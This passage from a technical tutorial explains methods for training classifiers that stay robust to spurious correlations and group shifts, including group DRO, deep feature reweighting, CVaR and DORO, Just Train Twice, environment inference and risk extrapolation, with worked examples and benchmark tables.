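A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds could still classify the bird once the background was removed. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore keeps the ERM network fixed except for its last layer, which it retrains, as in logistic regression, on a small held-out set in which the groups are equally common. In the reported experiments, DFR matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with much less computation.

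The network in this experiment had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs and may have learned its bird features from them. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a second object in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half, but the digit predicted it perfectly in training. The networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Retraining the last layer can help only if the rest of the network has extracted the information needed. A new last layer could still identify the bottom object with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing. It was much less accurate when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is far more complex than the digit.

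Later tests found other limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, suggest this is because many image networks average each feature over the whole picture before the last layer, which mixes information about the object with information about its surroundings. They replaced either the relevant or the spurious part of an image and measured how much predictions changed. The relevant part accounted for 70 percent of the change in an ERM network, 82 percent after DFR, and 96 percent in a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

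### Comparisons from 2026

Recent papers still use group DRO and DFR as baselines. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports the worst-group accuracy of networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Chew and Wang trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from scratch on six image datasets, and the last column shows their results averaged over all six.

| Method | Waterbirds (Luo and colleagues) | CelebA (Luo and colleagues) | Six-dataset average (Chew and Wang) |
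|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2 | 44.6 | 71.3 |
| Subsampling | not reported | not reported | 80.4 |
| Upweighting | not reported | not reported | 80.8 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82.2 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 81.7 |

The methods that use group labels or balanced data all clearly beat ERM, but the differences among them are small and none is consistently best. In Chew and Wang's results, group DRO is the best of these methods on Waterbirds, subsampling on a set of computer-generated animal pictures, and DFR on CelebA. The last column is not comparable with the others, because Chew and Wang measure accuracy on all examples that break the spurious correlation, pooled together. On CelebA, ERM scores 90.8 percent by that measure and 44.6 percent by Luo and colleagues'. Both teams also propose new methods that outperform some of these baselines, so they had less reason to tune the baselines thoroughly.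 Luo and colleagues' method does not use group labels, and the next section covers methods of that kind.

These benchmarks also provide favourable conditions. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave Waterbirds a validation set with as many birds on the wrong background as on the right one, and warned that tuning would be harder without it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a harder case, with very little data and a spurious correlation that was extremely strong in the validation set too. This left too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. Methods based on explanations of a model's decisions generally outperformed group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of training images to break the correlation, was the most consistent.

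That ranking needs some caution because Bender co-invented the top-ranked method, and because the study applied group DRO to already biased networks, although developers normally use it from the start of training. The finding about validation data does not depend on the ranking, and it affects every method in this section. Several of the methods need group labels, which Delzer and Bender say are often infeasible to produce by hand.

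### How many examples are needed

Learning theorists study the same objective under the name multi-distribution learning. The learner can request labelled examples from any of $k$ distributions, and must find a classifier whose worst risk across these distributions is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any member of $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. Collecting enough data to learn each distribution separately takes on the order of $kv/\epsilon^2$ examples in total for a class of VC dimension $v$.

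Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) showed in *On-Demand Sampling* that a learner can do much better by deciding as it goes which distribution to sample next. Their method resembles group DRO in that one procedure improves the classifier while another shifts attention to the distributions where it does badly. For a finite class, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}|+k\log k}{\epsilon^2}$$

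examples. A single distribution already requires $\log|\mathcal{H}|/\epsilon^2$, so the extra distributions add to the cost instead of multiplying it. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) establishes the corresponding result for classes of finite VC dimension, $(v+k)/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, and this matches the known lower bound. For 1,000 hospitals and a linear classifier with $v=1{,}601$, the product $kv$ is about 1.6 million and the sum $v+k$ is 2,601.

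This result has two practical limits. The optimal method produces a randomized classifier, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a single deterministic classifier can require far more data. The learner must also be able to obtain new examples from the distribution it currently performs worst on. A hospital network that is still collecting scans could direct its labelling budget this way, but someone working with a fixed dataset such as CelebA cannot get more images of blond men.

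### Choosing groups, regularization and step size

The groups should separate examples where a suspected spurious feature gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one, but they don't need to do so exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender and four irrelevant attributes added, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 for the correct groups and 37.8 for ERM. But finer groups are easier to memorise because each contains fewer examples. If a group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, so it can receive most of the weight while the other groups get worse.

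The regularization and the number of epochs should be tuned together, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy under group DRO and upweighting often peaked early and then declined. Their best group DRO setting for Waterbirds used a penalty of 1 and about 6 of the 360 epochs allowed.

Idrissi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 throughout. If two groups had losses of 0.2 and 1.0, a step size of 5 would put 98 percent of the weight on the second group in one update, and the weights could swing back as soon as the first group's loss rose. With a step size of 0.001, a thousand updates would raise the ratio of the weights to only 2.2, so a short training run would amount to upweighting.

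Most of these errors are visible if the developer plots each group's weight, along with its training and validation accuracy, after every epoch.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy near 100 percent in every group, with validation accuracy low or falling in the smallest | Too little regularization | Raise the penalty or stop earlier |
| Low accuracy in every group, in training and validation | Too much regularization | Lower the penalty or train longer |
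| Training accuracy similar across groups and below 100 percent, with the smallest group far behind in validation | No allowance for group size | Raise $C$ |
| The largest groups behind the smallest in validation | Too much allowance for group size | Lower $C$ |
| Weights close to their starting values although the losses differ | Step size too small | Raise $\eta_q$ |
| Weights and losses swinging between groups | Step size too large | Lower $\eta_q$ |
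| One group holding nearly all the weight without improving | Wrong labels, or a group that is inherently harder | Inspect its examples |

With only a few dozen validation examples in a group, some of these patterns will appear by chance. The curves also don't show whether a group is missing. If the groups are A and B, the developer would see no sign in the plots of a problem with cows on a beach.

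## How to train for the worst case without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but developers often have only a pooled training set with no group labels. They can instead train the model to perform well under the worst of a range of reweightings of the examples, or they can infer groups from the data and train on those.

### Reweighting the examples

The first approach puts an uncertainty set around the training distribution $P$. For another distribution $Q$ and an example $z=(x,y)$, let $w(z)$ be the probability of the example under $Q$ divided by its probability under $P$. The risk under $Q$ is then $\mathbb{E}_P[w(z)\,\ell(z)]$, so the ratios act as weights on the losses. An f-divergence measures how uneven the weights are:

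$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w(z))\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(w)=w\log w$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. An f-divergence ball contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most some radius $\rho$. No new examples can enter, because $Q$ must give probability zero to anything that has probability zero under $P$.

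The simplest limit on the weights is a cap. If no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, the worst $Q$ gives weight $1/\alpha$ to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest. Its risk is the average loss over that worst fraction, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Training usually relies on an equivalent form, called the dual:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

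where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. To see why, take any allowed weights and any $\eta$. The weights average one, so $\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)]$, and because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, this is at most the expression in braces. The two are equal for the worst weights when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest.

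Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have a loss of 1.0. The mean is 0.28, and the CVaR at 20 percent is the average of the two worst losses, 1.0. The dual objective is 0.28/0.2 = 1.4 at $\eta=0$ and 1.2 at $\eta=0.05$. Any $\eta$ between 0.1 and 1.0 gives $\eta+(1-\eta)=1.0$, which is the minimum. At 50 percent, the CVaR is the average of the five worst losses, 0.46.

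The developer minimizes the objective over the model's parameters and $\eta$ together. Examples with losses below $\eta$ contribute no gradient, so each step trains only on the hardest examples. Like group DRO, the method needs regularization or early stopping.

### Hidden groups that the set covers

Consider a group that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data. Its distribution gives weight $1/\pi$ to its own examples and zero to all others. If $\pi\ge\alpha$, that weight is within the cap, so the group's distribution belongs to the uncertainty set and

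$$R_g(\theta)\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

This holds for every group of that size, including groups nobody has thought of. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result for a family of f-divergences. They build on Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), who applied the chi-square set to groups that are unknown in training, and on Duchi and Namkoong (2018), who derived the dual forms. The bound is also useful for checking a model. For example, a classifier with an overall error of 2 percent can err on at most 20 percent of any group that makes up a tenth of the data.

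A group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data has a chi-square divergence of $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$ from the full data distribution, so a ball of that radius around the full distribution includes the group. For a group of 20 percent, the radius is 2. Zhai and colleagues use $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 8 for the same group and is larger than necessary for any group that makes up less than half the data.

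When the radius is small, the worst chi-square risk has a simple form:

$$\max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The worst weights are $1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell])/\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)$, and the formula is exact as long as none of them is negative. The ten losses above have a standard deviation of 0.36. With $\rho=0.02$, the weights are 0.9 for the low losses and 1.4 for the high ones, and the worst risk is 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.352. At $\rho=2$ the low losses have weight zero, and the worst risk is 0.28 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.0, the same as the CVaR at 20 percent.

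### Moving the examples

Reweighting cannot produce a cow on sand if the training data contain none. A Wasserstein ball can include such examples because it contains distributions in which the training examples have moved. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. With a radius of $\rho=0.05$, the worst case may move every example by 0.05, or one example in ten by 0.5. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst risk is at most $R_P+L\rho$. With $L=2$, the mean loss of 0.28 could rise to at most 0.38.

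Finding the worst distribution in the ball is difficult for a neural network. A common simplification replaces the limit on distance with a price $\gamma$, which turns the problem into a separate search for each example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')\big\}\Big],$$

where $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving $z$ to $z'$. Training alternates between finding a nearby version of each example with a higher loss and updating the model on it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi developed this approach to make classifiers robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. An infinite cost for changing a label ensures that only the inputs move. Even a network with zero training loss can keep learning, because its loss may be high close to a training example.

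The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes connections between DRO, regularization and adversarial training. Using the chi-square set is a form of regularization because it penalises variation in the losses, while using the Wasserstein set means training on perturbed inputs, as in adversarial training. How much a Wasserstein ball helps with the cow on the beach depends on how the distance between images is measured. If it is measured pixel by pixel, replacing grass with sand produces a photograph far from the original, and a ball large enough to include it also contains many images that no camera would produce.

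### Why the result can be the ordinary classifier

For classification, reweighting sets have a basic weakness that Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, demonstrated for f-divergence balls. With 0-1 loss, every mistake costs the same, so the worst weights simply go to the mistakes. For CVaR this gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

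A model with a lower error rate therefore never has a higher CVaR. Suppose the developer pools equal numbers of photographs from sources A and B and loses the record of each photograph's source. As before, the ground rule errs on 10 percent of the pool and the shape rule on 20 percent.

| $\alpha$ | CVaR of the ground rule | CVaR of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
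| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The shape rule is not better at any value of $\alpha$. Cows on sand make up 5 percent of the pool, so the set covers them at $\alpha=0.05$, but it gives a bound of 1 for the shape rule's error on this group, when the actual error is 0.20. The bound is too high because the set also contains a distribution made up entirely of the shape rule's mistakes, which no real target is likely to resemble.

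Training uses smoother losses than 0-1 loss, but Hu and colleagues prove two related results for these too. First, if the class contains every function and the data are unlimited, then for standard classification losses and a differentiable $f$, some solution of the robust problem predicts the most probable label for each input under the training distribution, as ordinary training aims to do. The second result is for finite data and any class of models with a single real-valued output. At a solution, each example's weight depends only on its loss and rises with it. The weighted gradient is therefore also the gradient of a steeper loss, so the solution is a stationary point of ordinary training with that loss. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss $\ell$, with a slope $e^{\ell}$ times as large. Steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers.

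Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured their error under the worst shift in class proportions within a fixed radius. Reweighting individual examples gave a higher error than ERM on five datasets, the same error on one and a lower error on two. Reweighting whole classes, so that only their proportions changed, gave a lower error than ERM on seven of the eight. On census data, the error was 30.4 percent for both ERM and example reweighting, and 19.1 percent for class reweighting. They propose that the developer group the data using her knowledge of likely shifts, but this again requires group labels.

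CVaR can still change a trained network despite these theorems. Zhai and colleagues tested it on CelebA with 16 overlapping groups, and worst-group accuracy rose from 53.9 percent with ERM to 66.4 percent with CVaR, while average accuracy fell from 95.0 to 82.8 percent. CVaR did best with $\alpha=0.1$. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8 percent of the data, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it at that setting, and the gain has to come from how the network trained.

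### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, and as a model improves, mislabelled examples make up a larger share of its worst cases. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5 percent of CelebA is noise. If all of that noise were wrong labels, a perfect classifier would have an error of 0.005 against the recorded labels and a CVaR of 0.63 at $\alpha=0.008$.

Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-square training were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated between epochs. The researchers then trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, repeating this process until they had done it five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust methods became stable and accurate. Randomly flipping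 20 percent of the labels brought the problem back but affected ERM only slightly. The label flips are clearer evidence than the removals, because the removed examples may have included rare but correct ones.

The DORO method discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and computes the robust risk on the rest. In the earlier example, discarding 10 percent leaves eight losses of 0.1 and one of 1.0, so the CVaR at 20 percent falls from 1.0 to 0.6. If one of the two original losses of 1.0 is due to a wrong label, DORO may discard the correctly labelled example and keep the mislabelled one, because their losses are equal.

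| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. DORO improved every result, though by less than a point for chi-square on CelebA. Its guarantee is weak. For a loss whose mean square is at most $\sigma^2$, Zhai and colleagues bound the worst-group risk by the larger of three times the DORO risk and $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}/\alpha$. With $\sigma=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the second quantity is about 1.5, so the bound does not constrain an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filtering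 can fail even when the task is just estimating a mean.

Wrong class labels can also harm methods that use group labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30 percent of the training labels in Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6 to 52.2 percent. Their method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that fit a reference set well, instead of using losses to choose the weights. The reference set consists of validation examples, mostly or entirely from the minority groups, and POTER compares it with training examples of the same recorded class in the feature space of a pretrained network. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it looks unlike the waterbirds on land in the reference set.

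Flipping the same 30 percent of labels lowered POTER's worst-group accuracy from 90.9 to 85.3 percent. On CelebA, POTER's fell from 90.4 to 78.2 percent, while group DRO's fell from 89.3 to 54.8 percent. However, POTER needs a validation set with correct class labels and group labels.

### Uncertainty sets built from generative models

Two papers from 2026 consider only distributions that a generative model can produce. This is meant to allow new inputs, which an f-divergence ball excludes, without allowing the absurd ones that a Wasserstein ball can include.

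Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, define the uncertainty set with a generator, either a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, or a variational autoencoder, which generates data from a compressed code. The set in their method, GAS-DRO, contains every distribution the generator can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a budget. They prove that this loss, plus terms that do not depend on the generator's parameters, bounds the KL divergence from the training distribution to the generated one. This divergence can stay finite when the generator produces inputs that never occur in training. The KL ball described earlier excludes such inputs because it uses the divergence in the opposite direction.

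Training alternates between the generator and the predictor. The generator learns to produce data on which the predictor has a high loss, with a penalty that grows whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget. The predictor then trains on this data.

Wen and Yang trained forecasting models on electricity data from California for 2023 and 2024 and tested them on 14 datasets from other years and regions. The table gives the mean squared error.

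| Training method | Average over 14 test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with added generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Adding generated data without any worst-case search gave a lower average error than training against the KL and Wasserstein sets, so the generator itself probably accounts for part of GAS-DRO's advantage. Adding the worst-case search reduced the average error by another 40 percent.

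Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a version called GDRO that works with any generator that can be sampled. They choose a second family of generators and allow only those whose samples are close to the first generator's. They measure closeness with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed measure of how far one set of samples must move to match another. They tested GDRO on deciding how much stock a shop should order and how a robot should move among pedestrians, rather than on classifiers.

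| Uncertainty set | Average cost of retail orders | Collisions in 200 robot tasks | Arrivals in 200 robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
| KL | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Wasserstein | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 1,712 | not tested | not tested |
| GDRO | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

The robot collided more often with the Wasserstein set than with no robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to perturbed paths that no longer followed the learned patterns of pedestrian movement. On the retail data, GDRO lowered the cost by only 2 percent, and GAS-DRO raised it by 39 percent because it ordered far too much. Each method performed best in its own developers' experiments, so their ranking remains uncertain.

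Neither set of results resolves Hu and colleagues' objection about classification, because forecasting and ordering stock use the same graded loss in training and in use. Plausibility also depends on what the generator has learned. A generator trained only on cows on grass may never produce a cow on sand, however large the budget.

### Training twice

The second approach replaces the missing group labels with guesses. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduces a method (JTT) that uses the mistakes of one model to train another:

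1. Train a model with ERM, using regularization or early stopping so that it does not fit every example.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model with these examples upweighted by a fixed factor.
4. Choose the stopping time and the factor by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

In the pooled photographs, the first model learns the ground rule, and its mistakes are exactly the 10 percent of photographs where the pairing fails. Multiplying their weight by $k$ makes the ground rule's weighted error $0.1k/(0.9+0.1k)$. The shape rule's error stays at 0.20 because its mistakes do not depend on the ground. The second model therefore learns the shape rule once $k$ exceeds 2.25. But if the class also contains the reversed ground rule, which labels every animal on sand a cow, that rule becomes best once $k$ exceeds 36. Any factor between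 these values works, but the pooled data do not show these limits.

The method also depends on which mistakes the first model makes. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that a first model that overfits the training data leaves few mistakes to collect. Wrong labels are also a problem, because the method upweights mislabelled examples along with real mistakes. If 10 percent of the labels in the pool are wrong at random, the ground rule appears to err on 9 percent of photographs because the pairing fails and on another 9 percent because the label is wrong. Half of the upweighted examples are then mislabelled photographs with the usual pairing, on which the wrong answer lowers the training loss.

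### Inferring environments

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), searches for groups more directly:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments.
3. Adjust these probabilities so that the reference model violates invariance as much as possible, meaning that the best way to use its output differs between the environments.
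4. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model is the ground rule, the most extreme division puts the photographs it classifies correctly in one environment and those it gets wrong in the other. The ground rule then has an error of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while the shape rule has an error of 0.20 in both, so group DRO chooses the shape rule. Group DRO chose the ground rule when the environments were the original sources A and B. If the reference model relies on something other than the spurious feature, the division can be wrong, and the second stage then trains on misleading groups.

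### A tree of easy and hard examples

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, keep the inferred groups in the final model. Their neural classification tree starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, it splits each class into an easy branch of examples it classified correctly and a hard branch of examples it misclassified. Each branch gets its own output, which is trained first with the rest of the network fixed, then together with it. The network can split again, up to three rounds in all. For a new image, the output with the highest score gives both the class and the branch.

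Garg and colleagues calculate how well a first model's mistakes identify minority examples. If 95 percent of examples follow the spurious correlation and the model's predictions follow the spurious feature 98 percent of the time, then 72 percent of its mistakes come from the other 5 percent of examples. In the experiments, 82 percent of the landbirds on water went to the hard branch for landbirds, and 73 percent of the blond men went to the hard branch for blond hair.

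The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, with scores that Garg and colleagues took from earlier papers. ExMap also infers groups, by clustering maps of the image regions a trained network relies on.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3 | 40.3 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1 | 86.9 |
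| ExMap | None | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 89.3 |

All the inferred-group methods greatly improve on ERM, and the best come close to group DRO. Small differences between their scores mean little, because the scores come from papers with different tuning procedures. Jo and colleagues, for instance, list JTT at 83.8 percent on Waterbirds. The tree gained nothing over ERM on a digit dataset with one rare digit, scoring 93.7 percent to ERM's 93.9. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn.

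### The labels that remain in validation

JTT and EIIL need no group labels for training, but they use them to choose settings. For CelebA, this cuts the number of images that need group labels from 162,770 to 19,867. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose settings for CVaR and DORO, and found that choosing models by the lowest CVaR or DORO risk was not satisfactory. If the validation data has group labels, DFR is also worth trying, since it scored higher than JTT and EIIL on both datasets in the table.

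The tree uses its own branches instead of group labels for validation. It stops splitting when the lowest accuracy on any of the four inferred groups falls clearly below its previous best. However, building the balanced validation set for Waterbirds required knowing the groups. The CelebA result is therefore better evidence that the method works without group information, because it uses the dataset's standard split.

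### When pooled data cannot reveal the groups

All of these methods assume that the feature a network learns first is the unreliable one. The pooled data cannot confirm this. Besides sources A and B, imagine two others, in which the ground rule is right on 90 percent of photographs in both, and the shape rule on 85 percent in one and 75 percent in the other. If the two rules' mistakes are independent within each source and for each animal, both pairs of sources produce exactly the same pool:

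| | Right in the pool | Sources A and B | The other two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rule | 90 percent | 95 and 85 percent | 90 and 90 percent |
| Shape rule | 80 percent | 80 and 80 percent | 85 and 75 percent |

The stable feature is shape in the first case and ground in the second, but no method can distinguish the two cases. JTT and EIIL would favor shape in both, so they would discard ground in the second case even though it is the reliable feature there.

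*ZIN* (2022), by Lin and colleagues, concludes that no method can learn invariant features from pooled data without further assumptions or information. Its method learns to assign examples to environments using only auxiliary information about each example. It looks for the assignment that most violates invariance, then trains an invariant model on the resulting environments. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for success in a fairly general setting. For the photographs, random file numbers would not help, but a record of which camera took each one would be enough if each camera belonged to a single source. The developer could then see whether the ground rule or the shape rule changes between cameras.

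### Choosing between the two approaches

The errors of an ordinary, early-stopped model are a good guide to which approach fits the data.

1. Read about a hundred of its training errors. If many are due to wrong labels, correct those first, because both approaches would give them extra weight.
2. If most of the remaining errors contradict one identifiable shortcut, such as the ground, infer groups. Before training, ask someone who knows the field whether that shortcut is likely to fail in the target, since the pooled data cannot show it.
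3. If the errors have no common pattern and the loss measures the real cost of a mistake, as in forecasting, use CVaR or a chi-square set. Set $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group that needs protection.
4. For classification without a common pattern, use CVaR only if the error rate is well below $\alpha$, and keep the model only if it beats tuned ERM on a validation set with group labels. Otherwise, spend the effort on recording groups.

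## How to train for domains more extreme than those seen

When a developer knows which domain each training example came from, she can compare a model's risk across domains. Risk extrapolation (REx) favours models whose risks are both low and equal across the training domains, in case new domains differ in the same ways as the training domains but to a greater degree.

The usual test case is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built from images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label for 80 percent of images in the first training domain, 90 percent in the second and only 10 percent in the test domain. These are the error rates of a classifier that uses only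 colour and of one that uses only shape:

| Classifier | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal amounts of data from each training domain, ERM selects colour because its average error is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the alternative. Group DRO also selects colour, because its worst-case error is 0.20, compared with 0.25. Both then misclassify 90 percent of the test images.

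### Minimax REx

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues propose two versions of REx. Minimax REx is group DRO with negative weights allowed, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_e R_e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta).$$

The right-hand side follows because the worst-case weights give every domain the minimum weight and add all the remaining weight to the domain with the highest risk. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, any difference between the domains' risks is penalized more heavily, and in the limit the objective is finite only for models with exactly equal risks across domains.

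The objective is $0.20-0.10\,\lambda_{\min}$ for the colour classifier and 0.25 for the shape classifier, whatever the value of $\lambda_{\min}$. Minimax REx therefore selects the shape classifier when $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −0.5. At −0.5, the weights are 1.5 on the first domain and −0.5 on the second, which corresponds to a domain where colour agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and is as accurate as shape.

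### When an extrapolated domain can exist

An affine combination of domains is a real distribution only if $\sum_e\lambda_e P_e(x,y)$ is nonnegative for every possible example. This is easy to check in Colored MNIST, where the training domains differ only in how often colour agrees with the label. Weights of 8 and −7 give an agreement rate of 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10 percent, the same as in the test domain. With $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the colour classifier's objective is 0.90, which equals its test error. Colored MNIST is an ideal case for REx because its test domain lies on the line through the two training domains.

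As with the cows and camels, negative weights can produce impossible domains. The limit applies in both directions, so a set of domains large enough to contain the test domain also contains a domain with an agreement rate of 160 percent.

The problem grows when several features vary. Krueger and colleagues describe four training domains with two independent binary features. The first feature is present in 40 or 60 percent of examples and the second in 10 or 90 percent, in all four combinations. With $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the first feature's frequency can range from 20 to 80 percent, which is plausible, but the second's can range from −70 to 170 percent, which is impossible. This happens because REx extends each feature's variation in proportion to how much it varied across the training domains, even when its frequency is already close to 0 or 100 percent.

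### Variance REx

The second version, variance REx (V-REx), adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

The colour classifier's risks have a variance of 0.0025, so its objective is $0.30+0.0025\beta$. The shape classifier's objective is 0.50, so V-REx selects it once $\beta$ exceeds 80. This calculation divides the variance by $m$ and sums the risks. Dividing by $m-1$ or averaging the risks would lower the threshold to 40, and either change alone is enough. A developer who copies $\beta$ from a paper should therefore check both conventions.

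A network can also combine the two rules. If it could use colour on a random share of images and shape on the rest, the best share for colour would be $40/\beta$ for any $\beta$ above 40. It would still use colour on half the images at $\beta=80$, and on 0.4 percent of them at $\beta=10{,}000$. In the Colored MNIST runs of Krueger and colleagues, $\beta=100$ gave the lowest risk on the worse training domain, so group DRO would select that solution. Larger values made performance more even across domains.

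Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than minimax REx. With two domains, minimax REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks, while V-REx penalises its square. The gradient of the V-REx penalty with respect to the risks therefore shrinks gradually as the risks approach each other. The gradient of the minimax penalty stays the same size and abruptly changes sign when the other domain's risk becomes the higher one.

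Both versions can raise the risk on an easy domain. In each V-REx gradient step, domain $e$ has the weight

$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e-\bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. For the colour classifier, the weight of the second domain is $1-0.05\beta$, which is negative once $\beta$ exceeds 20. Training then increases the loss on that domain. The move from colour to shape raises the error from 0.10 to 0.25 on the second domain and from 0.20 to 0.25 on the first. A developer who looks only at training domains would see REx do worse than ERM on both of them.

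### Protection against covariate shift

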